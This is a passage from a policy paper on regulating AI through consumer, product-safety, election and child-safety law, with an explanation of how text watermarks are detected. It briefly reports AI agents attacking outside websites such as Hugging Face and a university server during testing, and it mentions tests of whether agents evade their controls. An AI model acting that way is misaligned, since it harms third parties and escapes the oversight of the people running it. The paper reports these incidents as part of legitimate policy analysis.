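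The state supported this request with a different kind of evidence. The June complaint concentrated on ChatGPT's users, while the motion also cited the breach of Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites. The attorney general, statute and court were the same. This suggests that a new description can bring in a new policy tool without a new venue, although the state also had new facts and a political opening. Earlier that month, Altman had endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development. The state argued in the motion that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

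That argument works better as rhetoric than as a legal argument. An executive who wants the whole industry to slow down has not agreed to an order that binds only one company. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September, so it could argue that there was no emergency. The state could reply that a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

The larger difficulty is that consumer law is hard to apply to AI development. Florida's statute covers conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something of value. Training a model in another state is none of these. The design-defect claim likewise concerns ChatGPT as it reaches users. An agent that attacks Hugging Face during a test has not harmed a Florida customer, and OpenAI could object that Florida is trying to control what it does in another state.

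The state's best answer is probably that it need not treat development itself as a violation. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI sold a dangerous product without adequate safety testing. If a court accepts that, it might require better testing of the next product to prevent the same violation, much as the FTC attaches conditions to a company's future conduct. That requirement would be easier to defend for models that OpenAI plans to put into ChatGPT than for a research model that it never releases. At the start of October, the motion was pending and the court had not decided whether Florida's consumer law reaches that far.

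### The EU AI Act as product-safety law

The European Union (EU) can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article gives it a general power over AI safety. The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. The EU's Court of Justice enforces this condition. In 2000 it annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because the ban did not do enough to remove barriers to trade. The officials who drafted the AI Act therefore had to justify it partly as a way of preventing 27 different sets of national rules, whatever their other concerns were.

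The EU already had a model for product-safety law, although a market law does not have to take that form. Since the 1980s it has regulated goods such as toys and machinery by setting essential requirements in law and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act applies this method to *high-risk* AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

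The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The provider then carries out a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. If it does, the provider signs a declaration and applies the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. National authorities monitor the market afterwards and can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

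For most of the sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system, and no independent check is required. Companies that follow official European standards are presumed to comply, so a regulator that takes the product-safety approach depends heavily on those standards being ready. The standards were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules partly for that reason.

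The Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. A law that regulates the market can do little about a weapon that a government builds for its own army, and the treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. This exclusion suits a toaster, which can hardly hurt the public before it leaves the factory, better than it suits AI agents, which attacked outside websites while their developers were still testing them.

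General-purpose models were the hardest to fit into this structure. The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified a system by its intended purpose, and a model that can write a poem, screen job applicants or find flaws in software has no single purpose to classify. Governments in the EU's Council began adding text on general-purpose AI late in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. The European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models in 2023. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the models, but a compromise kept some binding duties.

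Under that compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and follow a policy on copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold under SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, which makes the rule less likely to miss models it should cover, as the plant-pest rule missed bluegrass.

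The table separates the features that the Act inherited from product law from those that negotiators added.

| Feature of the Act | Origin | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment, CE marking and recalls for high-risk systems | Product law | The EU already used these tools for physical goods |
| Reliance on technical standards | Product law | Legislators set the goals and specialists fill in the details |
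| Duties that start mainly when a system reaches the market | Product law | A product usually endangers the public only after sale |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights by public bodies and some companies that use AI | Added in negotiations | The harm can depend on who uses a system and on whom |
| Right to complain to an authority, and to an explanation of some decisions | Added in negotiations | The person a system judges is often not its buyer |
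| Duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for systemic risk | Added in negotiations | Such models have no single intended purpose |
| Commission enforcement against providers of those models | Added in negotiations | National market authorities were poorly placed to supervise a few global developers |

The duties for general-purpose models do not include CE marking or conformity assessment. They look more like the risk regulation that Kaminski describes, and some apply before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can demand access to a model for evaluation, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a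 developer that keeps a model only for internal research may fall outside them.

The EU case partly supports the steering claim. The legal basis pushed officials to describe AI in market terms, and they then drew most of the original tools from the product-safety tradition. But when legislators saw that these tools did not fit general-purpose models, they wrote different ones into the same act on the same legal basis. An agency like the FTC cannot do that, because it has to work within its existing statute. The frame therefore seems to constrain officials who enforce laws much more than legislators who are still writing them.

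### Acting now under old law

The best argument for using existing law is that it is already in force. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, while states and private litigants went ahead on their own (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The FTC began an inquiry in the summer and issued compulsory demands in October. By contrast, the EU took more than four years to get from the first draft of its AI Act to the first binding duties for general-purpose models.

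Courts also have some advantages over legislatures. A judge has to rule on a properly filed motion, whereas a committee chair can ignore a bill. Litigation can force a company to produce internal documents, which may later help legislators write better rules. Calvert Cliffs shows that a court can change an industry's practice without taking a position on the underlying science.

But enforcement is fast mostly at the start. Investigators can send a subpoena within weeks, while a contested order may take years. The argument over which court should hear Florida's case took up much of the summer. An order would also bind only the company in the case, so if Florida won everything it asked for, only OpenAI would need independent safeguards for new models.

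Laws that protect customers can even discourage caution. After the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action. They alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown, according to Lau and colleagues. To a customer, an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. A statute on frontier AI could authorise such an agreement, or make it unnecessary by imposing the same limits on everyone. The FTC, which enforces both competition and consumer protection law, can decline to bring a case, but it cannot stop customers from suing.

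## Case evidence: election law, deepfakes and watermarking

A fake recording of a candidate deceives voters much as a false advertisement deceives customers, but no American agency has the power over political speech that the FTC has over advertising. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephones and broadcasters, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on campaign money and disclaimers in political advertisements. When deepfakes became an election issue in 2024, each commission had authority over part of the problem.

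### The Biden robocalls

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to stay home. On 8 February the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law against unwanted calls. The law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that callers may still use such voices under the restrictions that already applied to recorded ones, which often include getting the recipient's consent. The FCC's press release (2024) therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal.

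This legal condition concerns how the caller produced the voice, not whether the message is false. It could cover a campaign that used a synthetic voice to remind people of the correct polling date, but not a human impressionist who dialled voters one at a time and told them the same lie. The New Hampshire calls imitating Biden probably hastened the ruling, but the FCC was already examining the issue. It had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

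The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for displaying a false caller ID, not for using AI. New Hampshire prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count, so the penalty came under telephone law, although election law described the wrong much better.

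### Who could require a disclosure

In May 2024 the FCC's chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed a rule on AI-generated content in political advertisements on radio and television. According to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, stations would have to ask advertisers whether an ad contained such content. If it did, they would have to broadcast a disclosure just before or during the ad and record the use of AI in their public files. The Desk reported that social media, streaming video and podcasts fall outside the FCC's jurisdiction, so the rule would not have covered many of the places where deepfakes spread most easily.

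The FEC's Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey (2024), objected even to this, writing to Rosenworcel that Congress had given the FEC sole authority over disclaimers in political communications. He relied on a 1988 appeals court decision that stopped the Postal Service from imposing its own disclaimer rules on political fundraising letters. He also warned that a new rule would take effect only weeks before the election and might discourage stations from carrying political ads. Three days later the FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub (2024), disagreed, telling Rosenworcel that a 2002 campaign finance law had specifically authorised the FCC to regulate certain disclaimers. She deferred to the FCC on the extent of its own powers.

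Axios (2024) warned that the dispute between the agencies could end with no federal requirements, which is close to what happened. The FCC voted 3–2 along party lines in July 2024 to put the proposal out for comment. In his dissent, Commissioner Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted against it, called the proposal an echo of a Democratic National Committee initiative (Carr, 2024). The FCC issued no final rule before the election, and Carr became its chairman in January 2025.

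The FEC had been considering a petition from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, since July 2023. The petition asked it to clarify that the federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covers deceptive AI ads, and 52 members of Congress wrote in support of new rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*. On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted not to write a rule and instead adopted an interpretation, which its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes as an explanation of how existing regulations apply. The commissioners reasoned that the ban is "technology neutral" and already covers AI.

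The ban on impersonation is narrow. It applies to candidates and their agents who pretend to speak for an opponent, and to people who pose as a candidate or party to raise money. An independent group that publishes a fake video of a candidate without asking for money in the candidate's name would usually be outside it.

The officials in this dispute all framed the issue as AI in election advertising, so framing cannot explain why they disagreed. The election frame narrowed the choice of regulator to two agencies, but within that choice, party better predicted each official's position. Cooksey cited the FEC's jurisdiction to oppose another agency's rule, and the FEC then declined to make its own. Claiming jurisdiction can therefore keep an issue away from a willing regulator without committing anyone else to act.

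CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the FEC had only two members and could not enforce campaign finance law, because it needs four to act. In July, a Republican and a Democratic member of the House had asked the FEC for help with AI.

### Kohls v. Bonta and the state laws

With little federal law on election deepfakes, states passed their own. By November 2026, 31 states had such laws, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026). Courts have tested California's laws most thoroughly.

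In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Newsom denounced the video and on 17 September signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The social media company X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later brought challenges too.

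One of the laws, AB 2839, applied to people who posted deepfakes. It covered realistic fake images or audio likely to harm a candidate's chances or undermine confidence in an election, and it let anyone who received them sue. It allowed parody only with a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024).

Mendez issued the final decision in *Kohls v. Bonta* in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in August 2025. California had compared AB 2839 to the laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits, but Mendez rejected both comparisons. Fraud requires that someone relied on a falsehood and suffered for it, while AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely". Defamation law compensates people for injury to their own reputations, but AB 2839 let almost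 any viewer sue. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that helped one.

Mendez therefore applied *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding constitutional test, under which a state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. He accepted that California had a compelling interest because deepfakes threaten elections, and he cited the Biden robocalls. But the state had not shown that narrower measures would fail. It could, for instance, have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote, let only injured candidates sue, or relied on fact-checking. Mendez also found the law too vague and wrote that its disclaimer would "kill the joke" (Bloomberg Law, *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'*, 2025).

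The election frame gave California its compelling interest, but it also put the law in the area where American courts protect speech most strongly. Several of the alternatives Mendez listed, such as defamation, privacy and copyright claims, would treat the same video as an injury to one person. That frame is easier to defend in court but protects voters much less, because they have no claim of their own and may have voted before the candidate wins the case.

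The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes that users reported. Mendez struck it down too, but on a different ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He ruled that it was preempted by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. X's lawyers, Cahill (2026), are defending that ruling in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026.

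Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled the same way. In January 2026 a federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional in another case brought by The Babylon Bee, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported. In Montana, a political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers, and three of the candidates complained to the state. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that a judge ruled for the committee in September. The order is narrower than that headline suggests. It protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana may still enforce the law against others, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes.

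Minnesota's law, which carries criminal penalties, remains in force. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reported. The judges ruled on whether the challengers had standing and needed urgent relief, not on whether the law violates free speech. Earlier in the case, the trial judge threw out an expert declaration for the state because it contained citations that AI had made up, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

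These cases show a weakness in laws that define an offence by the technology used. Powers Gardner and Cleland point out that under a narrow definition of AI, a liar can avoid the law by switching to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. They would punish the deception, whatever tool produced it. The cases do not show that most of the 31 laws would fail, because challengers naturally pick the broadest ones.

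### Labels in California, Europe and China

A watermarking requirement avoids some of the constitutional problems because it applies to content on any subject and puts the duty to label on the company whose software made the content, not on the person who posts it. A company could still argue that the state is compelling it to speak, but it would find it harder to argue that the state is favouring one political viewpoint. California adopted this approach in SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed in the same month he vetoed the frontier bill SB 1047. The EU and China have adopted similar rules.

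| | California: SB 942 | EU: AI Act, Article 50 | China: labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for generators already on the market | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video, audio, text and virtual scenes |
| Duty on AI providers | Hidden mark, the option of a visible label, and a free detection tool | Mark that software can read | Visible label in many cases, and a hidden mark in the file's data |
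| Duty on others | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027; cameras must offer it from 2028 | Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them, as must publishers of some unreviewed text on public matters | Platforms must check uploads; users must declare AI content |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general, city and county lawyers | National market authorities | Cyberspace Administration of China |

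California's SB 942 applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, which can be fined $5,000 for each day of a violation. The hidden mark has to identify the provider, the AI system and its version, and the time of creation. The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a later law postponed the date and added the duties on platforms and camera makers. In Europe, a breach of Article 50 of the EU AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Parliament and Council agreed in May 2026 to give existing generators the extra months to comply.

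China's rules are the most extensive. A platform that finds a hidden mark in an upload must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user has declared the content AI-generated, or its software detects signs of AI, the platform must label the content as possibly or probably AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or hide a label. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

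The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the rules in March 2025 with the ministries for industry and public security and the broadcasting regulator. The CAC took the lead because Chinese leaders saw synthetic media mainly as a problem of controlling information. It has had national authority over online content since 2014 and works closely with the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace. When a face-swapping app became popular in 2019, officials asked who could use such tools to spread rumours or disturb public order. The CAC already handled rumours and had experience making platforms police their users. It issued rules on labelling deepfakes that year and broader ones in 2022. A science ministry could have written technical standards for watermarks, but it had no comparable control over platforms.

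This seems to strongly support only part of the steering claim. Officials in Sacramento described the problem as one of transparency for consumers and voters, those in Brussels as one of trust in a common market, and those in Beijing as one of public order, yet they all chose much the same tool. The frame seems to have had more influence on who enforces the tool and on the duties that accompany it, such as China's requirement that platforms sort uploads by how suspicious they look. Even that influence is hard to separate from the CAC's power, which predates generative AI and reflects the Party's long-standing priorities.

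China's information frame also produced a check before release, which American election law has not. Before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the CAC. The assessment largely covers the chatbot's answers, including whether they stay within political limits. Models that companies use only internally are exempt, however capable they are.

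### How software detects a text watermark

Watermarking a picture is relatively easy because software can alter thousands of pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Text has less room for hidden changes. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one solution, which is to influence a language model's choice of words.

A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and several words would usually fit. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary randomly into two halves, then makes the words in one half, the favoured list, slightly more likely. The list changes with every word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can later rebuild the lists, without access to the model, and count how many words in a text were on the favoured list for their position.

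Suppose a text has 200 words. A person who knows nothing of the key will use favoured words about half the time, so the expected number is 100. The actual number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130 favoured words, the *z-score*, which measures how many standard deviations the count is from the expected number, is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2

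If the words behave like independent coin tosses, about one unmarked text in 75,000 would reach 130 or more. Reaching 130 is therefore good evidence that a generator using this key produced much of the text. It is not quite proof, especially for anyone who checks many texts, because the same threshold would wrongly flag about 13 of every million unmarked essays.

The test is much less reliable on short texts. If 13 of 20 words are on the list, the share is still 65%, but the z-score is only 1.3, and an unmarked text would score at least that high about 13% of the time. The test also works poorly on predictable text, such as a quoted law or standard computer code, because the model has few alternatives.

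A low watermark score establishes very little about a text's origin, because the text may come from a person, another company's model, or the watermarked model with heavy editing afterwards. A high score doesn't show who asked for the text or whether it is true.

The score doesn't measure the model's dangerous abilities either, because the calculation uses only the key and the words. Text from a model that can break into computer networks and text from a much weaker model could both score 4.2. To find out whether a model can break into networks, someone has to give it that task under controlled conditions and see how far it gets. The agent that ran commands on a university's server in 2026 caused trouble through those commands, so a perfect watermark on its prose would not have stopped it.

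### Adoption and reliability

Watermarking works well enough to use on a large scale. Google DeepMind tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. But companies have commercial reasons not to use it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that OpenAI had developed a text watermark it considered highly effective but had not released it, partly because nearly a third of ChatGPT users surveyed said it would put them off.

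Before the new laws took effect, voluntary adoption of marking and labelling was patchy. In a 2025 study of 50 widely used image generators, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found that 38% had adequate hidden marking and 18% visibly labelled deepfakes. A mark also does little for ordinary viewers if platforms ignore it. When the publication *Indicator* posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on large platforms in 2025, the platforms labelled only about 30% of them. China's rules directly address this failure by platforms, and California's will from 2027.

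Watermarking appears less effective against deliberate deception. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a determined person can defeat current watermarks or make genuine content look AI-generated. People can also use a generator that doesn't add a watermark. The EU's draft code of practice on labelling therefore asked providers to combine several techniques. That should catch more content from ordinary users, who have no reason to hide its origin, but it will probably do much less against organised fraud or a foreign influence campaign.

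Election officials now worry less about fake advertisements from candidates than about fake evidence of fraud, according to Powers Gardner and Cleland. In California's June 2026 primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting. A watermark would help expose such a video only if its maker used a compliant tool and left the watermark intact. Marking the genuine footage may be more useful, because an election office could then show which version came from its own camera.

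### What labelling can contribute

Newspapers checking photographs and courts examining recordings would need to know where the material came from even if every frontier model were safe, so it would be unfair to judge these laws as failed attempts at frontier oversight. Origin data can also help victims of fabricated sexual images and people whose voices fraudsters have cloned. A label that works on most content from law-abiding companies is useful for these purposes, provided that nobody treats its absence as proof that something is real.

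Labelling may also give governments technical capacity that they can use elsewhere. The US centre for evaluating AI, CAISI, worked on both synthetic content and the testing of advanced models when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 it hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, whose agenda included both subjects. At the meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. This may mean that the two subjects support each other, or that money and staff time went to synthetic content instead of testing. There is no good evidence that the $11 million would otherwise have gone to testing.

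Detecting deepfakes and testing frontier models require only partly overlapping skills. An engineer who can detect altered audio may not know how to test whether an AI agent will evade its controls. Record-keeping is more likely to serve both kinds of work. SB 942 requires the hidden mark to name the system and its version, so an investigator who finds a marked file in a fraud or influence campaign could learn which model produced it and when. An incident report on a frontier model would need the same information.

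## Case evidence: child safety and age verification

Labeling a chatbot as software does not change what it says to a teenager. In 2024 and 2025, several American families sued chatbot companies after their children died by suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family for help. Officials already had institutions and tools for protecting children online from years of responding to the harms of social media, and most of the first chatbot laws drew on them.

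### Social-media institutions take up chatbots

In 2023, more than 40 states sued Meta, alleging that it designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children hooked. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that had groomed children, encouraged eating disorders and told children to hide things from their parents. *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the letter at length. The attorneys general called flattering and delusional answers "dark patterns", a term that consumer lawyers already used for websites and apps that manipulate people.

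The FTC also reused a method from its earlier study of social media. In September 2025 it sent orders for information under section 6(b) to seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, asking how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children, enforced age limits and made money from users' attention. Fortune (2025) reported the inquiry alongside a warning to OpenAI from California's attorney general. The FTC had sent similar orders to nine social-media and video companies in 2020, and the resulting report took nearly four years. Such orders can inform later cases, but they do not themselves change the product.

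Other tools came from laws on phones and app stores. From 2027, California's AB 1043 will let parents enter a child's age when they set up the child's device, which will then tell apps the user's age bracket. The Governor of California (2025) announced AB 1043 together with SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, and a law on social-media warnings. SB 1119, which California enacted in 2026, borrows more directly from earlier law. If the device signal does not settle a user's age, the company must use the age rule in the state's 2024 law on addictive social-media feeds (CalMatters, 2026).

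The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, considers this borrowing a mistake. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and bans were ineffective for social media, and that legislators are now applying them to a different technology. ITIF prefers an opt-in "child flag" that parents set once on a device, better parental controls, and targeted rules for conversations about suicide.

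The criticism is right about an important difference between chatbots and social media. Most harmful material on social media comes from other users, but a chatbot's harmful replies come from the company's own product, which the company can test and change. An age check leaves that product unchanged for everyone who passes. But the child flag also controls access, and it closely resembles AB 1043. The attorneys general also went beyond social media tools and asked for safety tests before release, independent audits that regulators could review, and recalls of chatbots whose dangerous answers a company could not stop. These requests resemble frontier oversight, although a letter cannot compel anyone to comply.

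### What the chatbot laws require

The most prominent federal bill is the GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. The original version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would have required everyone who used an AI chatbot to open an account and prove their age. Hawley's rewritten version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), applies these requirements only to AI companions, which it defines as chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship or emotional interaction. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and bar minors from using companions. Every chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and not a licensed professional. Each violation of the age rules could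 cost up to $250,000.

The rewriting also reduced the bill's reach over AI development. The original made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it might draw minors into sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The later version applies only to making such a chatbot publicly available, and it bars the US attorney general from using the Act to write rules on AI development that go beyond the Act's listed duties.

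The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Supporters argue that AI companions manipulate children who are too young to resist. Civil-liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*).

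A rival bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, went to the Senate Commerce Committee instead. It would require risk assessments before companies offer chatbots to children, and annual independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The sponsors of both bills describe chatbots as a danger to children, so that description cannot explain why the bills went to different committees. The GUARD Act's criminal penalties and Hawley's seat on the Judiciary Committee are better explanations.

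A third bill, the CHATBOT Act from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, centres on parental controls. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that families differ in how they want to supervise children. The House overwhelmingly passed its own online-safety package in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four competing proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

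States moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. Washington enacted a law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids sexually explicit content for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies were seeking wording in these laws that would exempt some of their main products.

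The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, was an early model. It requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The knowledge requirement is a weakness, because a company that never asks about age has fewer duties. Fixing this requires a way to find out how old users are.

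### How age checks work and how often they fail

A passport or driving licence gives an exact birth date, but a child can use someone else's unless the service also compares the photograph with the user's face. Some adults have neither document. Account data is less intrusive. A bank or app store that has already checked someone's age can pass on the result, although someone else may be using the phone. An age signal that relies on parents will be wrong if they enter the wrong age. Hawley's version of the GUARD Act accepts documents, account data and any other "commercially reasonable" method that can identify adults, but not a typed birth date alone.

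Face estimation software guesses a person's age from a photograph or video. It needs no document, but it makes many mistakes near the age limit. In 2024 the US standards institute NIST tested six programs and reported that the average error on visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 in 2014. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years (3.1 × √(π/2)).

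A person aged sixteen and a half passes a check set at 18 if the software overestimates their age by at least 1.5 years, or 0.39 standard deviations, which happens about 35% of the time. If the service accepts only people who look at least 25, the error must be at least 8.5 years, or 2.2 standard deviations, which happens about 1.4% of the time.

The table extends this calculation to a million minors spread evenly over ages 13 to 17 and a million adults spread evenly over ages 18 to 67. Each person tries once.

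| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass | Adults wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 273,000 | about 31,000 |
| 25 | about 11,000 | about 141,000 |

Raising the age threshold to 25 keeps out most of the minors who would otherwise get through, but it stops more than four times as many adults. About 110,000 of those adults are aged 18 to 24 and would have to prove their age another way. The GUARD Act's standard of "reasonable certainty" does not specify which result is good enough.

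These figures are only an illustration. Real errors vary with age, sex and camera quality, and an average over all ages may not hold for teenagers. Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, has reported that in its own tests its software correctly judged 99.93% of people aged 13 to 17 to be under 25. At that rate 700 minors in a million would pass, though a vendor's tests on cooperative people probably overstate the software's accuracy. A teenager who wants to get in can try again in different light or ask an older friend to sit in front of the camera.

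### Circumvention, privacy and free speech

The best evidence on how people avoid age checks comes from pornography sites. Lang and colleagues studied internet searches in American states that had introduced these checks. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, but searches for a large site that did not comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The search data does not include users' ages, so some of these searches may have come from adults who disliked the checks. Chatbot users have another way to avoid age checks, because anyone with a suitable computer can download an open-weight model and run it without an account.

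Age checks also create records that criminals can steal. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted in disputes about their age. Hawley's bill would require companies to encrypt such data and delete it when they no longer need it. The Discord breach suggests that appeals need as much protection as the original check, because adults wrongly blocked by the software will often have to send in a document.

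The Supreme Court made age verification easier to defend in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring it for sites with a large share of sexual material. But the ruling concerned material that is obscene for minors, which most conversations with a companion chatbot are not, and in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Courts also have not decided how far chatbot output counts as protected speech. In a case over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence and allowed product-liability claims to proceed, and the parties later settled. The California committee's staff concluded that the First Amendment allows a state to stop an AI system that operates on its own, at least until a court definitively rules otherwise.

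Laws that require companies to assess their products also face legal risks. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess whether their designs exposed children to harmful content, because the requirement made companies give opinions on controversial speech. Companies might challenge risk assessments for chatbots on similar grounds.

### Tools that reach the company

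An age check can keep a 15-year-old away from a dangerous chatbot, but it doesn't protect a vulnerable 19-year-old. Some child-safety measures go further and require the company to examine the product. The table compares these with measures that apply mainly to users.

| Measure | Main duty | Outside check on the product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Hawley's 2026 version) | Verify that users of companions are adults | None | Senate committee approved the bill in April 2026 |
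| SB 243 (California) | Disclosures, breaks and a suicide protocol | None | In force since January 2026 |
| AB 1064 (California, original version) | Classify AI systems by potential harm to children | Independent audits | Legislators narrowed it, then Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 1119 (California) | Assess and reduce risks before release, and limit minors' use | Independent audits, usually every two years | Enacted in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
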